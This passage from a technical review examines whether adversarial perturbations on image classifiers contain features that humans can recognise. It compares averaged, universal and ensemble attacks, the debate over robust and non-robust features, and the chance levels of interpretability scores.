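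The generation effect, the addition of features from another class, appears mainly in targeted attacks. When an image of a Siamese cat was attacked with "tiger" as the target, the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. When the target for an image of a hen was "cock", the perturbation made the crest larger and redder. Masking and generation correspond roughly to the suppression and promotion that Xu and colleagues measured in the logits, but the new terms describe what the perturbation looks like.

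The evidence for generation is thinner. The cat and the hen are illustrations, and before adding the perturbations to the photographs, the researchers enlarged them until the biggest change was half the full brightness range. They also chose pairs of similar classes. A hen needs only a few changes to become a cock, so different networks tend to produce the same ones. But there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, and when networks change the car in different ways, the features cancel in the average.

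### How recognisable the averages are

To test whether people could identify the averaged perturbations, the researchers divided the 200 perturbations from the BIM attack into four sets and had twelve people label the perturbations in each set, choosing from the 20 classes. After they dropped the highest and lowest score for each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is strong evidence that the averages contain recognisable shapes, because participants had to pick the right class themselves from unlabelled pictures.

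They did not have the resources to repeat the test with perturbations from single networks. Instead they used classifiers that had played no part in making the averages. For ImageNet this was VGG-16, a convolutional network, which also had to choose among the 20 classes. They ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the share of perturbations that the classifiers assigned to the true class of the original image:

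| Images | Attack | From one network | Averaged | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% | 5% |
| ImageNet | C&W | 4.5% | 38.0% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 9% | 63% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| MNIST | BIM | 18% | 57% | 10% |
| MNIST | C&W | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 17% | 68% | 10% |

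For photographs, the perturbation from a single network contained nothing the classifiers could use. People might do better, since they were far more accurate than VGG-16 on the averaged perturbations. For digits, however, a single C&W perturbation was as recognisable as the average, and the paper describes its features as already clear to the eye. But a digit is a few strokes on an empty background, so photographs may not behave the same way.

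A classifier's score is also an imperfect measure of human recognition. Menn and colleagues found that averaged perturbations for cats in CIFAR-10 were difficult to make out, yet the networks still labelled them "cat". When they fed pure random noise to four networks, one always labelled it "cat", two usually did, and the fourth always labelled it "bird". Some of the correct labels for cats may therefore be the default label for images without clear content. This can't explain the 63% for BIM, because a network that always gave the same label would score only 10%.

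### The object and the background

A perturbation could contain a recognisable shark without the shark being what fools the network. To test this, the researchers used ImageNet-S, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to the object. They cut each averaged perturbation along the object's outline, applied the two parts separately, and measured the accuracy of four networks that hadn't been used to produce the averages. The networks' accuracy on the original photographs was 81.8%.

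Before each perturbation was applied, its values were replaced with +0.02 if positive or −0.02 if negative, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, much as in the fast gradient method. The perturbations therefore differed only in their pattern of signs.

The object part reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although it covered about 55% of the picture. As the change per pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.1 in the version without noisy copies, the object part eventually brought accuracy down to 11.3%, while the background part levelled off above 61%.

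This is good evidence that the object matters more than the background to an attack that has to work on many networks, but weaker evidence about recognisable features. The researchers found such features hard to define precisely, so they counted everything inside the object's outline as human-identifiable, including any part of the pattern that looks like static. The experiment therefore tests the pattern's location more directly than its content. A more direct test of content would compare the averaged pattern with a noise-like pattern from a single network, with both confined to the same outline.

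The sign step may also have biased the comparison against the background. Where the networks' perturbations differ, they nearly cancel when averaged. Replacing each remaining value with ±0.02 then produces full-strength changes in more or less arbitrary directions. If the networks' perturbations are similar on the shark but differ on the water, the averaged background will be a poor attack, even though each network's own background perturbation may have been effective. Cutting up single-network perturbations in the same way would show whether this happened.

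Menn and colleagues tried to isolate the shape another way, by setting all the below-average values in an averaged perturbation to zero. This removed most of the background noise, and in their example, what remained still made ResNet50 mistake a wallet for a mailbag. The faint parts of the average therefore weren't needed in that case, but averaging had already removed most of what was specific to any one network.

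### What the average leaves out

An ordinary perturbation heatmap comes from one network and one photograph, whereas the average shows what thousands of perturbations have in common. In the calculation above, this shared part was only 1% of a single perturbation, but the true share could be much larger or smaller. We can't tell from a clear shark in the average how much of any single perturbation consists of that shark pattern.

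The researchers reply that averaging adds no new information, because the averaged perturbations still fool networks. In one comparison, the averaged perturbations were more effective than the originals. BIM perturbations made for ResNet-50 left three other networks with an average accuracy of 63.3%, while the averaged perturbations left them with 13.2%. But this comparison favours the average, which draws on 270 networks and so is likely to contain whatever fools networks in general.

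On ResNet-50 itself, the order was reversed. The single-network perturbations left it with an accuracy of 0.0%, and the averaged ones with 13.0%. C&W and DeepFool gave the same order. The part that averaging removes as noise is therefore not noise to the network that was under attack. It includes changes that fool that network very effectively, and they are the changes that people can't recognise. (ResNet-50 had the advantage of an attack made specifically for it, but that is also the usual situation when someone draws a heatmap.)

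The problem is especially clear in the sequel's test of the one-pixel attack, which searches by trial and error. The researchers used a version that changed just three pixels at a time. They ran it ten times on each network and averaged the results, and a masking effect appeared. No single perturbation in that experiment could have contained the outline of an object, since three dots don't form one. The shape is a property of the collection, and comes from where thousands of dots fell and what colours they had. That regularity still supports the view that networks are sensitive in similar places.

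Averaging can also bring out patterns that have nothing to do with the object. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations from a single network over 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph, a faint checkerboard appeared, and it became clearer with more noise. They linked the pattern to a known artefact of how networks process images. They also noticed halos around many objects but had no explanation for them.

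The tests with people also can't exclude the possibility that perturbations tend to follow strong edges in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. This could happen because a network's gradient depends on the photograph. An average would then show the shark's outline, and people would recognise it, even if the networks did not use that outline to identify sharks. Averaging perturbations from untrained networks with random weights would test this. If the shark still appeared, its presence in the original averages would be much weaker evidence that trained networks use its outline. The attack results make it unlikely that edges are the full explanation, because the averaged patterns fool trained networks, whereas random changes of the same size barely affect them.

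The researchers became more cautious between the two papers, and the ResNet-50 result is a good reason for that caution. In 2022 they called human-recognisable information the "key conspirator" behind wrong predictions and contrasted this with the belief that features people can't identify play a critical role. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* they still consider recognisable features important but note that their experiments "do not rule out other factors".

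Their weaker conclusion, that different attacks have something recognisable in common, is better supported. They compared the object parts of perturbations from different attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between attacks was 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations from one network and 0.43 to 0.64 for averaged perturbations.

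### One perturbation for many photographs

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues look for one perturbation that makes a given network assign the same target label to many different photographs, to learn what the network associates with that class. They argue that a perturbation for a single photograph can reflect only the peculiarities of that photograph, so its noisy appearance is poor evidence that the network recognises objects differently from people.

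They start with 256 random ImageNet photographs, none from the target class. One photograph, the seed, influences the result more than the others, and changing it gives a different version of the pattern. Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. The computer applies the current perturbation to the seed and 31 other photographs.
2. For each photograph, it calculates the gradient that would make the target label more probable. It rescales the average gradient of the 31 to match the size of the seed's, then gives each half the weight.
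3. It smooths this combined gradient over recent steps, tries a move in that direction and in the opposite one, and keeps whichever makes the target more probable.
4. If the perturbation has exceeded its l2 limit, the computer scales it back.

The steps repeat until the average probability of the target label reaches 80%. A change that helps with only one photograph, for instance by cancelling a detail in it, does little to raise this average, whereas a change that resembles part of a nail to the network will help with most of them. Over many steps, the repeated scaling back favours the patterns that most increase the target label's probability, and recognisable shapes begin to appear.

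The researchers then refine the perturbation by feeding it into the network as if it were a photograph and averaging the responses of the last convolutional layer into a coarse map. An automatic threshold divides the map into active and inactive regions. They multiply the perturbation by five in the active regions and erase it elsewhere. The attack then resumes, and they repeat the refinement every 50 steps until step 300.

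For VGG-16, the final perturbations contain shapes that the researchers match to target labels such as "nail" and "centipede". The researchers also show patterns from three other standard networks for two randomly chosen classes. They conclude that even standard networks have learned features that make sense to people, and that the case for a mismatch between the networks and human perception is "drastically" weaker. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) repeats the argument without the word "drastically".

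Neither paper reports a test in which people had to name the class from the pattern alone. The pictures come with their target labels, which helps viewers find the shapes, as with the unicycle frame. The researchers also tested the perturbations on other networks, which often classified them as the intended class with high confidence. This suggests that the patterns aren't peculiar to VGG-16, but it doesn't measure how well people recognise them. The labelling test with averaged perturbations is better evidence of human recognition.

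### Whether refinement creates the shapes

The refinement step may look suspect because it favours some parts of the perturbation and deletes others. Jalwana and colleagues reply that it uses no outside information about what objects look like. The map comes from the network under attack and the perturbation comes from the attack, so the procedure couldn't supply a picture of a nail that the network hadn't learned.

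This is a good answer to the objection that the researchers drew the nail themselves, but it doesn't show that an ordinary attack would have produced it. The method erases the perturbation in inactive regions and increases the rest fivefold before the attack resumes. After several rounds, the pattern is likely to be more compact and object-like than the one the first stage produced. The neat position of the shapes, in particular, is partly due to the map.

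The shapes don't seem to depend entirely on refinement. Jalwana and colleagues show patterns for "nail" emerging during the first stage, before any refinement. Akhtar and colleagues designed an attack without a refinement step that makes a model give a whole class of photographs one target label. When they removed the limit on the perturbation's size and ran the attack until it fooled VGG-16 on every unseen test photograph of the class, features of the target class appeared repeatedly across the perturbation.

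Removing the limit on perturbation size makes the comparison with ordinary attacks harder, though perturbations made without a limit are not always huge. In a related experiment on another network, MobileNet-V2, the average l2 norm needed to fool the network on 95% of the training photographs ranged from about 3,600 to 7,400, depending on the pair of classes. The limit in the ordinary l2 attacks was 4,500, so some of these perturbations would have met it.

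The number of photographs a perturbation has to work on makes a larger difference. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) compares ordinary perturbations with targeted universal ones, which have to work on many images. It finds that the universal perturbations have two properties in line with human perception that ordinary ones lack. They have semantic locality, which roughly means that the effective parts are compact regions with recognisable content, and spatial invariance, which means that the perturbation still works when moved across the image. They also contain a much weaker signal from non-robust features than ordinary perturbations do.

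This supports Jalwana and colleagues on what standard networks have learned, since the recognisable patterns come from such networks. It also limits what we can infer from their pictures about an ordinary heatmap. The attack finds a different kind of perturbation when one perturbation has to work on many photographs, so a nail in the many-image perturbation doesn't imply that a nail is hidden in the noise computed for one photograph.

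### Attacking many networks together

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the claim by computing a single perturbation against many networks at once, instead of averaging finished perturbations. Liu and colleagues used up to 64 networks and five target classes: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. As they added networks, the perturbations looked more like the target and became better at fooling networks outside the group. They infer that a larger group steers the attack towards features the networks share. They judged the resemblance from example pictures and did not test it on people.

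*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* had reported that targeted features cancel when the classes are very different. Liu and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When they averaged the networks' gradients at each step, the gradients conflicted more as the number of networks grew, and the combined gradient shrank towards zero. To avoid this, they used methods that find changes on which the networks agree.

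They suspect the conflict arises because the gradients of normally trained networks "commonly lack semantics" and point in random directions. If so, the recognisable target appears in the joint perturbation because the method searches for what dozens of networks have in common, and an attack on just one network need not produce it.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) contains more striking pictures. In one, an attack turned a bicycle into a snake by using parts of the frame as the snake's body. But the attacked network was designed to resist adversarial perturbations, and the attack could change each pixel value by up to 64 levels, eight times the limit in the experiments with 64 networks.

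## The case that perturbations exploit features people do not use

Training leads a classifier to use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. If some predictive patterns are faint and mean nothing to people, an attack can change the classifier's prediction by reversing them. The perturbation will then look like noise, although the network is responding to a real pattern in the data.

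Menn and colleagues' argument for recognisable features did not rule out patterns that people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues aimed to show that such patterns exist and that a network can classify ordinary photographs using little else.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. "How furry the picture looks" could be a feature, but so could a weighted sum of ten thousand pixel values that nobody would think of computing. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, and consider two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. With E for the average over the data, they then distinguish:

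- **Useful features**, for which E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0. The feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
- **Robustly useful features**, for which E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ. The feature still points to the right class, on average, after an attacker has done the worst to it.
- **Useful, non-robust features**, which are useful but fail the robustness condition for every γ from 0 upwards. An attacker can make them point to the wrong class.

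Suppose minivans have the label +1 and badgers −1. A feature that measures dark circles near the ground might have a usefulness of 0.8, which a small perturbation might lower only to 0.7, so the feature is robust. A fine texture might have a usefulness of 0.3, which a perturbation of the same size could lower to −0.2. The texture therefore helps with ordinary photographs but misleads the classifier under attack.

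This definition is very permissive. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust. The mixture predicts the label because it contains the useful feature, but an attacker can reverse that prediction by changing the fragile one. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) considers the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. The evidence that photographs contain distinct predictive patterns that people miss therefore has to come from the experiments, not the definition.

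Human perception is also not part of the definition. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but a feature can be brittle and still comprehensible. For example, a faint stripe that anyone would recognise at higher contrast is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse it.

### Training on the wrong labels

The main experiment works as follows:

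1. Train a standard network on a set of photographs.
2. For each photograph, pick a class t and compute a small targeted perturbation that makes the network answer t.
3. Replace the photograph's correct label with t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed photographs and their new labels, then test it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new label t is random in one version of the experiment and always the next class in the list in the other. In the second version, every CIFAR-10 cat gets the label "deer", and every picture labeled "cat" shows a bird. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an l2 norm of at most 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, a perturbation of the maximum size changes each pixel value by about 2 levels out of 255.

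| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally large, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, and 118 of them belong to "dog". Unless the researchers balanced the test set, a network that always predicted "dog" would be about 58% accurate.

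The new network's 43.7% accuracy is remarkable because it learned the label "cat" from perturbed pictures of birds. If it had learned that birds are "cats", it would misclassify ordinary birds and fail to recognise cats. If it had learned to detect a pattern that only triggers a quirk of the attacked network, it would do no better than guessing, because ordinary photographs of cats wouldn't contain that pattern. It can recognise ordinary cats only if they share a feature with the perturbed birds. The perturbation must have added that feature, yet people looking at the pictures still see birds.

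The researchers also tested this network on ordinary photographs with shifted labels, where a network that had learned "birds are cats" would do well. Their network scored only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the faint cue than from the visible bird. The result reversed when they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, one trained on images perturbed to fool it. A new network trained on the resulting images scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

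This explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to fool others. If independently trained networks learn similar non-robust features, reversing those features will affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the shifted data. The original network's perturbations more often fooled the kinds that learned more from this data.

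### What the replies changed

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), raises the concern that the perturbations in the version with random labels carry faint traces of robust features, the kind people can see.

Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and perturbations can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats, now at 1.1, and half show dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, so the feature slightly predicts the new label. With shifted labels, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, at −0.9, so the feature is negatively correlated with the new label.

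Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. It scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10's test photographs with the random labels and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, with the shifted labels. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features account for a larger share of the accuracy than the comparison suggests. The shifted version is therefore better evidence, and Goh finds it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy in that version.

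Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify normal images from mislabelled ones even when those have not been perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, then took the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these photographs scored 49.7% on the normal test. According to Wallace, the wrong labels contain information about the first network, and the new network partly recovers what the first had learned.

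Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but see it as the same phenomenon. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass "frog", the mistake contains the real information that frogs often appear against green. This seems right. Wallace's result supports the part of the original claim about real class information, but not the part about invisibility, since people can see a green background. The evidence that the information can be invisible comes from how small the perturbations are.

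Nakkiran's reply goes further, with perturbations that fool a network but teach a new one nothing about the true classes. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong label while holding ten others, trained separately, to the correct label. With L for the loss, f for the attacked network and fᵢ for the others, it minimises:

L(f, x, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct label)

Anything the networks have in common would raise the second term, so the attack has to rely on peculiarities of f. Nakkiran compared it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a size limit, and then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both. These are the results for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10:

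| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy after training on shifted labels: correct labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy after training on shifted labels: shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Engstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem for explaining the original result purely as copying. Both sets of labels match the attacked network's answers, but a new network can recover the true classes only from the PGD set.

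Nakkiran's conclusion that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well" is also a problem for anyone who claims that all perturbations exploit real features. Even with PGD, the new network didn't always rely mainly on the invisible cue. When Nakkiran limited the l-infinity norm of the perturbations, the network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it had relied more on what people can see.

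A toy example shows where such bugs could come from. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with some pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But fitting the wrong labels made the network fragile. Once it had fitted nearly all the training pictures, including the mislabelled ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

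Engstrom and colleagues replied that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, and a footnote in the original paper says so. Their claim that standard attacks at least partly exploit useful, non-robust features still stands. A heatmap can't show how much of an attack relies on such features, because a bug and a feature of the same strength produce the same colour.

### Shortcuts and interference

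*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are. It builds on another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which alters an unrelated picture until a network's late layer responds to it as it does to, say, a photograph of a cat. The altered picture resembles a cat if the network was adversarially trained, but a standard network produces a picture that carries the non-robust features of a cat without looking like one.

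Li and colleagues trained networks on such pictures in several ways. Besides ordinary supervised training with labels, they used self-supervised methods, which learn from the pictures alone, for instance by restoring noisy images. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned. The table gives its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet as a share of the accuracy that the same method reaches with natural photographs:

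| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion (restoring noisy images) | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive (matching altered copies of an image) | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, much like the meaningless trigger patterns that attackers can plant in training data. The robust features also came from supervised networks and still performed well, so the drop in performance of non-robust features isn't simply due to their coming from such networks. But a self-supervised method has no labels to guide it to a faint pattern, and may learn whatever is most visible instead. The results therefore show that non-robust features are hard to learn without labels, but not that they are uninformative. Li and colleagues do agree that the patterns look like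 noise to people.

Another explanation for the noise is that the perturbation mixes many ordinary features together. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The overlaps normally do little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose the "cat" feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 99 others. Changing one of these by 0.05 adds only 0.01 to "cat", but changing all of them adds 0.99, almost as much as a real cat would. The perturbation then consists of faint traces of 99 features unrelated to cats, and would probably look like static even if each feature were meaningful to people.

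Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally made small artificial networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. They can't control the overlap in a real image classifier, so the evidence for real classifiers is indirect. Their account of the relabelling experiment also seems incomplete. They suggest that the perturbations combine "genuinely useful circuits", but if the traces are unrelated to cats, it isn't clear why learning them would help a new network recognise cats.

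### Changing features instead of pixels

If pixel perturbations exploit patterns that people can't interpret, studying them won't teach people much about the network. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) take this view in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They find it hard to draw any lesson about other pictures from a pixel perturbation, except that the attack works.

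Their alternative uses BigGAN, a generator network that produces realistic pictures. The attack changes values in the generator's inner layers, where a small change can alter a shape or a texture, and the generator turns the result into pixels. The most successful version produces a square patch that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. The attack optimises this patch to cause a chosen wrong label across many photographs and positions.

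Further terms in the loss make the patch easier to describe. One penalises fine-grained patterns. Others favour patches that a network trained to spot generated pictures classifies as real, and that another classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the target. A patch meant to produce the label "fly" should therefore look like something other than a fly.

In the researchers' main example, the goal is to make a network classify photographs of bees as "fly". An ordinary pixel patch contained no coherent objects, but the generator's patch showed coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. When the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

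This is better evidence than a resemblance someone notices in a picture, because a description in words led to a correct prediction about a new image. It is therefore evidence of usefulness to a person, though a single success doesn't show how often such predictions fail. The researchers came up with the description themselves, and they used the confidence of another network, Inception-v3, to estimate how realistic people would find the patches.

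The circles also aren't evidence of what ordinary perturbations contain, because the generator and the extra loss terms were there to produce something recognisable. But they do show that people can recognise a feature, such as a coloured circle, without using it to identify an object, such as a fly.

### A non-robust feature can lie on the wheel

A perturbation heatmap can still highlight the parts of an object that people would point to, even if the attack exploits features they don't use. Non-robust features are defined by how well they predict the label and how easily an attacker can reverse them, regardless of where they are in the image. A fine texture in the rubber of the tyres, for example, might help a network recognise minivans. An attack that reversed this texture would change only the pixels of the wheel. The heatmap would then highlight a part that a person might also point to,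 even though the person would see a round black tyre and the network would be using a texture invisible to them.

Many predictive patterns probably lie on the object, because that is where photographs of different classes differ most reliably, but a predictive texture could also be in the road. So neither poor location alignment nor good alignment, even with importance maps collected from people, would count against Ilyas and colleagues. If they are right, we can't conclude that the network recognises wheels as we do just because the heatmap shows that the perturbation changed the wheel.

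The conflict is over content alignment. If the perturbation works by reversing patterns that mean nothing to people, showing people those patterns shouldn't help them name the object. Yet people could usually name the object from Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer between networks because the networks share non-robust features. The result is awkward for that explanation, because averaging over many networks should preserve whatever they share.

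Both sides could be partly right. The relabelling experiment with shifted labels shows that the new network didn't learn about cats from recognisable shapes. It doesn't rule out such shapes in the perturbations. In the leak example, the attack adds a faint "cat" to the picture of a dog, but the visible dog outweighs it. A perturbation could contain both a faint cat like this and patterns that people can't recognise, and those patterns could account for most of its effect on the network.

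Some non-robust features may also be recognisable under better conditions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people might miss them because our eyesight isn't sharp enough, or because we can't grasp fine patterns spread over the whole picture. Raising the contrast and removing the noise, which is roughly what averaging does, should help if the problem is eyesight, but not if people can't grasp the pattern even when it is plainly visible.

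An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by splitting each perturbation into the part that survives averaging over many networks and the part that doesn't. Researchers would then repeat the shifted-label training with each part alone, at equal strength, and ask people to name the target class from the same patterns. If people can name the class from one part, and training on that part also enables a new network to recognise ordinary cats, then people can recognise at least some non-robust features.

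## How to measure agreement between a heatmap and human perception

Most published scores for perturbation heatmaps compare the perturbation with a second map computed from the same network. Such a score can show that the perturbation falls on pixels the network is sensitive to. Measuring location alignment requires a map collected from people. The network-based scores are still worth examining, because papers use them to argue that perturbations are explainable and because a test with people would face some of the same statistical problems.

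### Two maps of what matters to the network

Papernot and colleagues (2016) introduced the adversarial saliency map in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* as a way to choose which pixels to attack. It scores each pixel value by how much raising it would help to produce a particular wrong label. In their 2018 paper on StrAttack, Xu and colleagues use a simplified version. With aᵢ for the slope of the target's logit at pixel value i, and bᵢ for the slope of the true class's logit, it is:

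score(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

In the original map, bᵢ is the sum of the slopes for all classes except the target. This takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Xu and colleagues kept only the true class. (Sadiku and colleagues print "or" instead of "and" in the condition. This must be a slip, because some scores would then be negative, and they describe the map as non-negative.)

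Here are the scores for four pixel values, along with the change an attack would make if it simply followed the slopes:

| Pixel value | a | b | Saliency score | Change (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Lowering pixel value 2 helps the attack as much as raising pixel value 1, but the formula counts only increases, so pixel value 2 gets a score of 0. An ordinary attack can move pixel values in either direction, so the map leaves out roughly half of the places where the attack works best. The map also treats the red, green and blue values of a pixel independently, which Xu and colleagues (2019) consider a weakness.

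The class activation map (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of the input gradient. Each unit in that layer produces a coarse grid of responses, with high values where the unit's preferred pattern appears. To calculate the logit for a class, the network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight for that class and adds up the results. The CAM applies the same weights without averaging first:

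CAM(i, j) = w₁ · f₁(i, j) + w₂ · f₂(i, j) + …

Here fₖ(i, j) is the response of unit k in cell (i, j), and wₖ is its weight for the class. Suppose a unit that responds to wheels has a weight of 2 for "minivan" and a unit that responds to leaves has a weight of −1. A cell where their responses are 3 and 1 gets a value of 5.

Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet50's last layer has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering a square 32 pixels wide. This grid is often too coarse to separate a wheel from the bumper beside it.

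### The interpretability score

The interpretability score (IS) measures how much of a perturbation falls on the pixels that such a map marks as important. With w for the perturbation, it is:

IS = ‖B ⊙ w‖₂ / ‖w‖₂

The mask B is 1 where the map exceeds a threshold and 0 everywhere else. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies inside B and 0 if none of it does. IS is a ratio of norms, so its square is the share of the squared change that lies in B. For example, an IS of 0.9 corresponds to a share of 81%. In the table above, B contains pixel values 1 and 4 if the threshold is 0. They account for 29 of the 55 units of squared change, so the IS is 0.73.

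Xu and colleagues (2018) compared the interpretability scores (IS) of StrAttack and C&W at thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile of the saliency scores, and StrAttack scored higher. They concede that the improvement looks small but point out that StrAttack changes far fewer pixels. When they used class activation maps (CAMs) instead of saliency maps on 500 ImageNet examples, the average IS was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for C&W.

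Sadiku and colleagues thresholded the saliency map at values from the 50th to the 90th percentile. GSE scored higher than the other group-sparse attacks, especially at high thresholds. The group-sparse attacks also beat PGD0 and Sparse-RS, two sparse attacks that don't favour clusters. Sadiku and colleagues take this as evidence that grouping improves explainability. But Sparse-RS is a black-box attack, which finds perturbations without using the network's gradient, so its perturbations would probably match a map of that gradient less well even if grouping had no effect.

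Xu and colleagues (2019) scored 5,000 adversarial examples against CAMs and two other maps, Grad-CAM++ and RISE. The choice of map made little difference, which they attribute to the large overlap between the masks. StrAttack scored highest and the iterated fast gradient method lowest.

### What chance alone would give

If B covers a fraction p of the entries and the squared change is spread independently of B, then B will contain about a fraction p of the squared change, and IS will be about √p. This chance level is 0.71 if B covers half of the entries and 0.32 if it covers a tenth. An IS of 0.7 is therefore no better than chance when the threshold puts half of the entries in B, but far above chance when it puts only a tenth there.

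The average score is lower if the perturbation is concentrated in a few places. If B covers 30% of the picture, a perturbation spread evenly over the picture scores 0.55. A single small cluster in a random position scores 1 if it lies inside B and 0 if it lies outside, so its average is 0.30. With eight equal clusters the average is about 0.52, so √p is slightly too strict as a chance level for a group-sparse attack. Moving the perturbation to random positions and recalculating the score gives the exact level.

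One also has to know how many entries B really keeps. The 50th percentile sounds as though B keeps half of them, but the saliency map gives 0 to every pixel value where either slope has the wrong sign. If the two signs are independent, three quarters of the scores will be 0. The 50th percentile is then 0 as well, and B keeps only the quarter of the entries with scores above it:

| Threshold | Share in B if no scores tie | Chance IS | Share in B if three quarters of scores are 0 | Chance IS |
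|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 70% | 0.84 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 50th percentile | 50% | 0.71 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 25% | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 90th percentile | 10% | 0.32 | 10% | 0.32 |

The true share depends on the network. It would be below a quarter if the two slopes usually had the same sign, for instance.

The missing signs also limit how high a good score can be. Suppose the slopes for the two classes are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. A perturbation that agrees perfectly with the gradient will then put about 41% of its squared change on the entries with non-zero scores, so its IS will be only 0.64.

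Sadiku and colleagues plot their curves on an axis labelled at 0.4 and 0.6, so their scores seem to lie in roughly the same range as these chance levels. The differences between attacks at the same threshold can still be real, but a score of this size doesn't by itself show that the perturbation is concentrated on the salient pixels.

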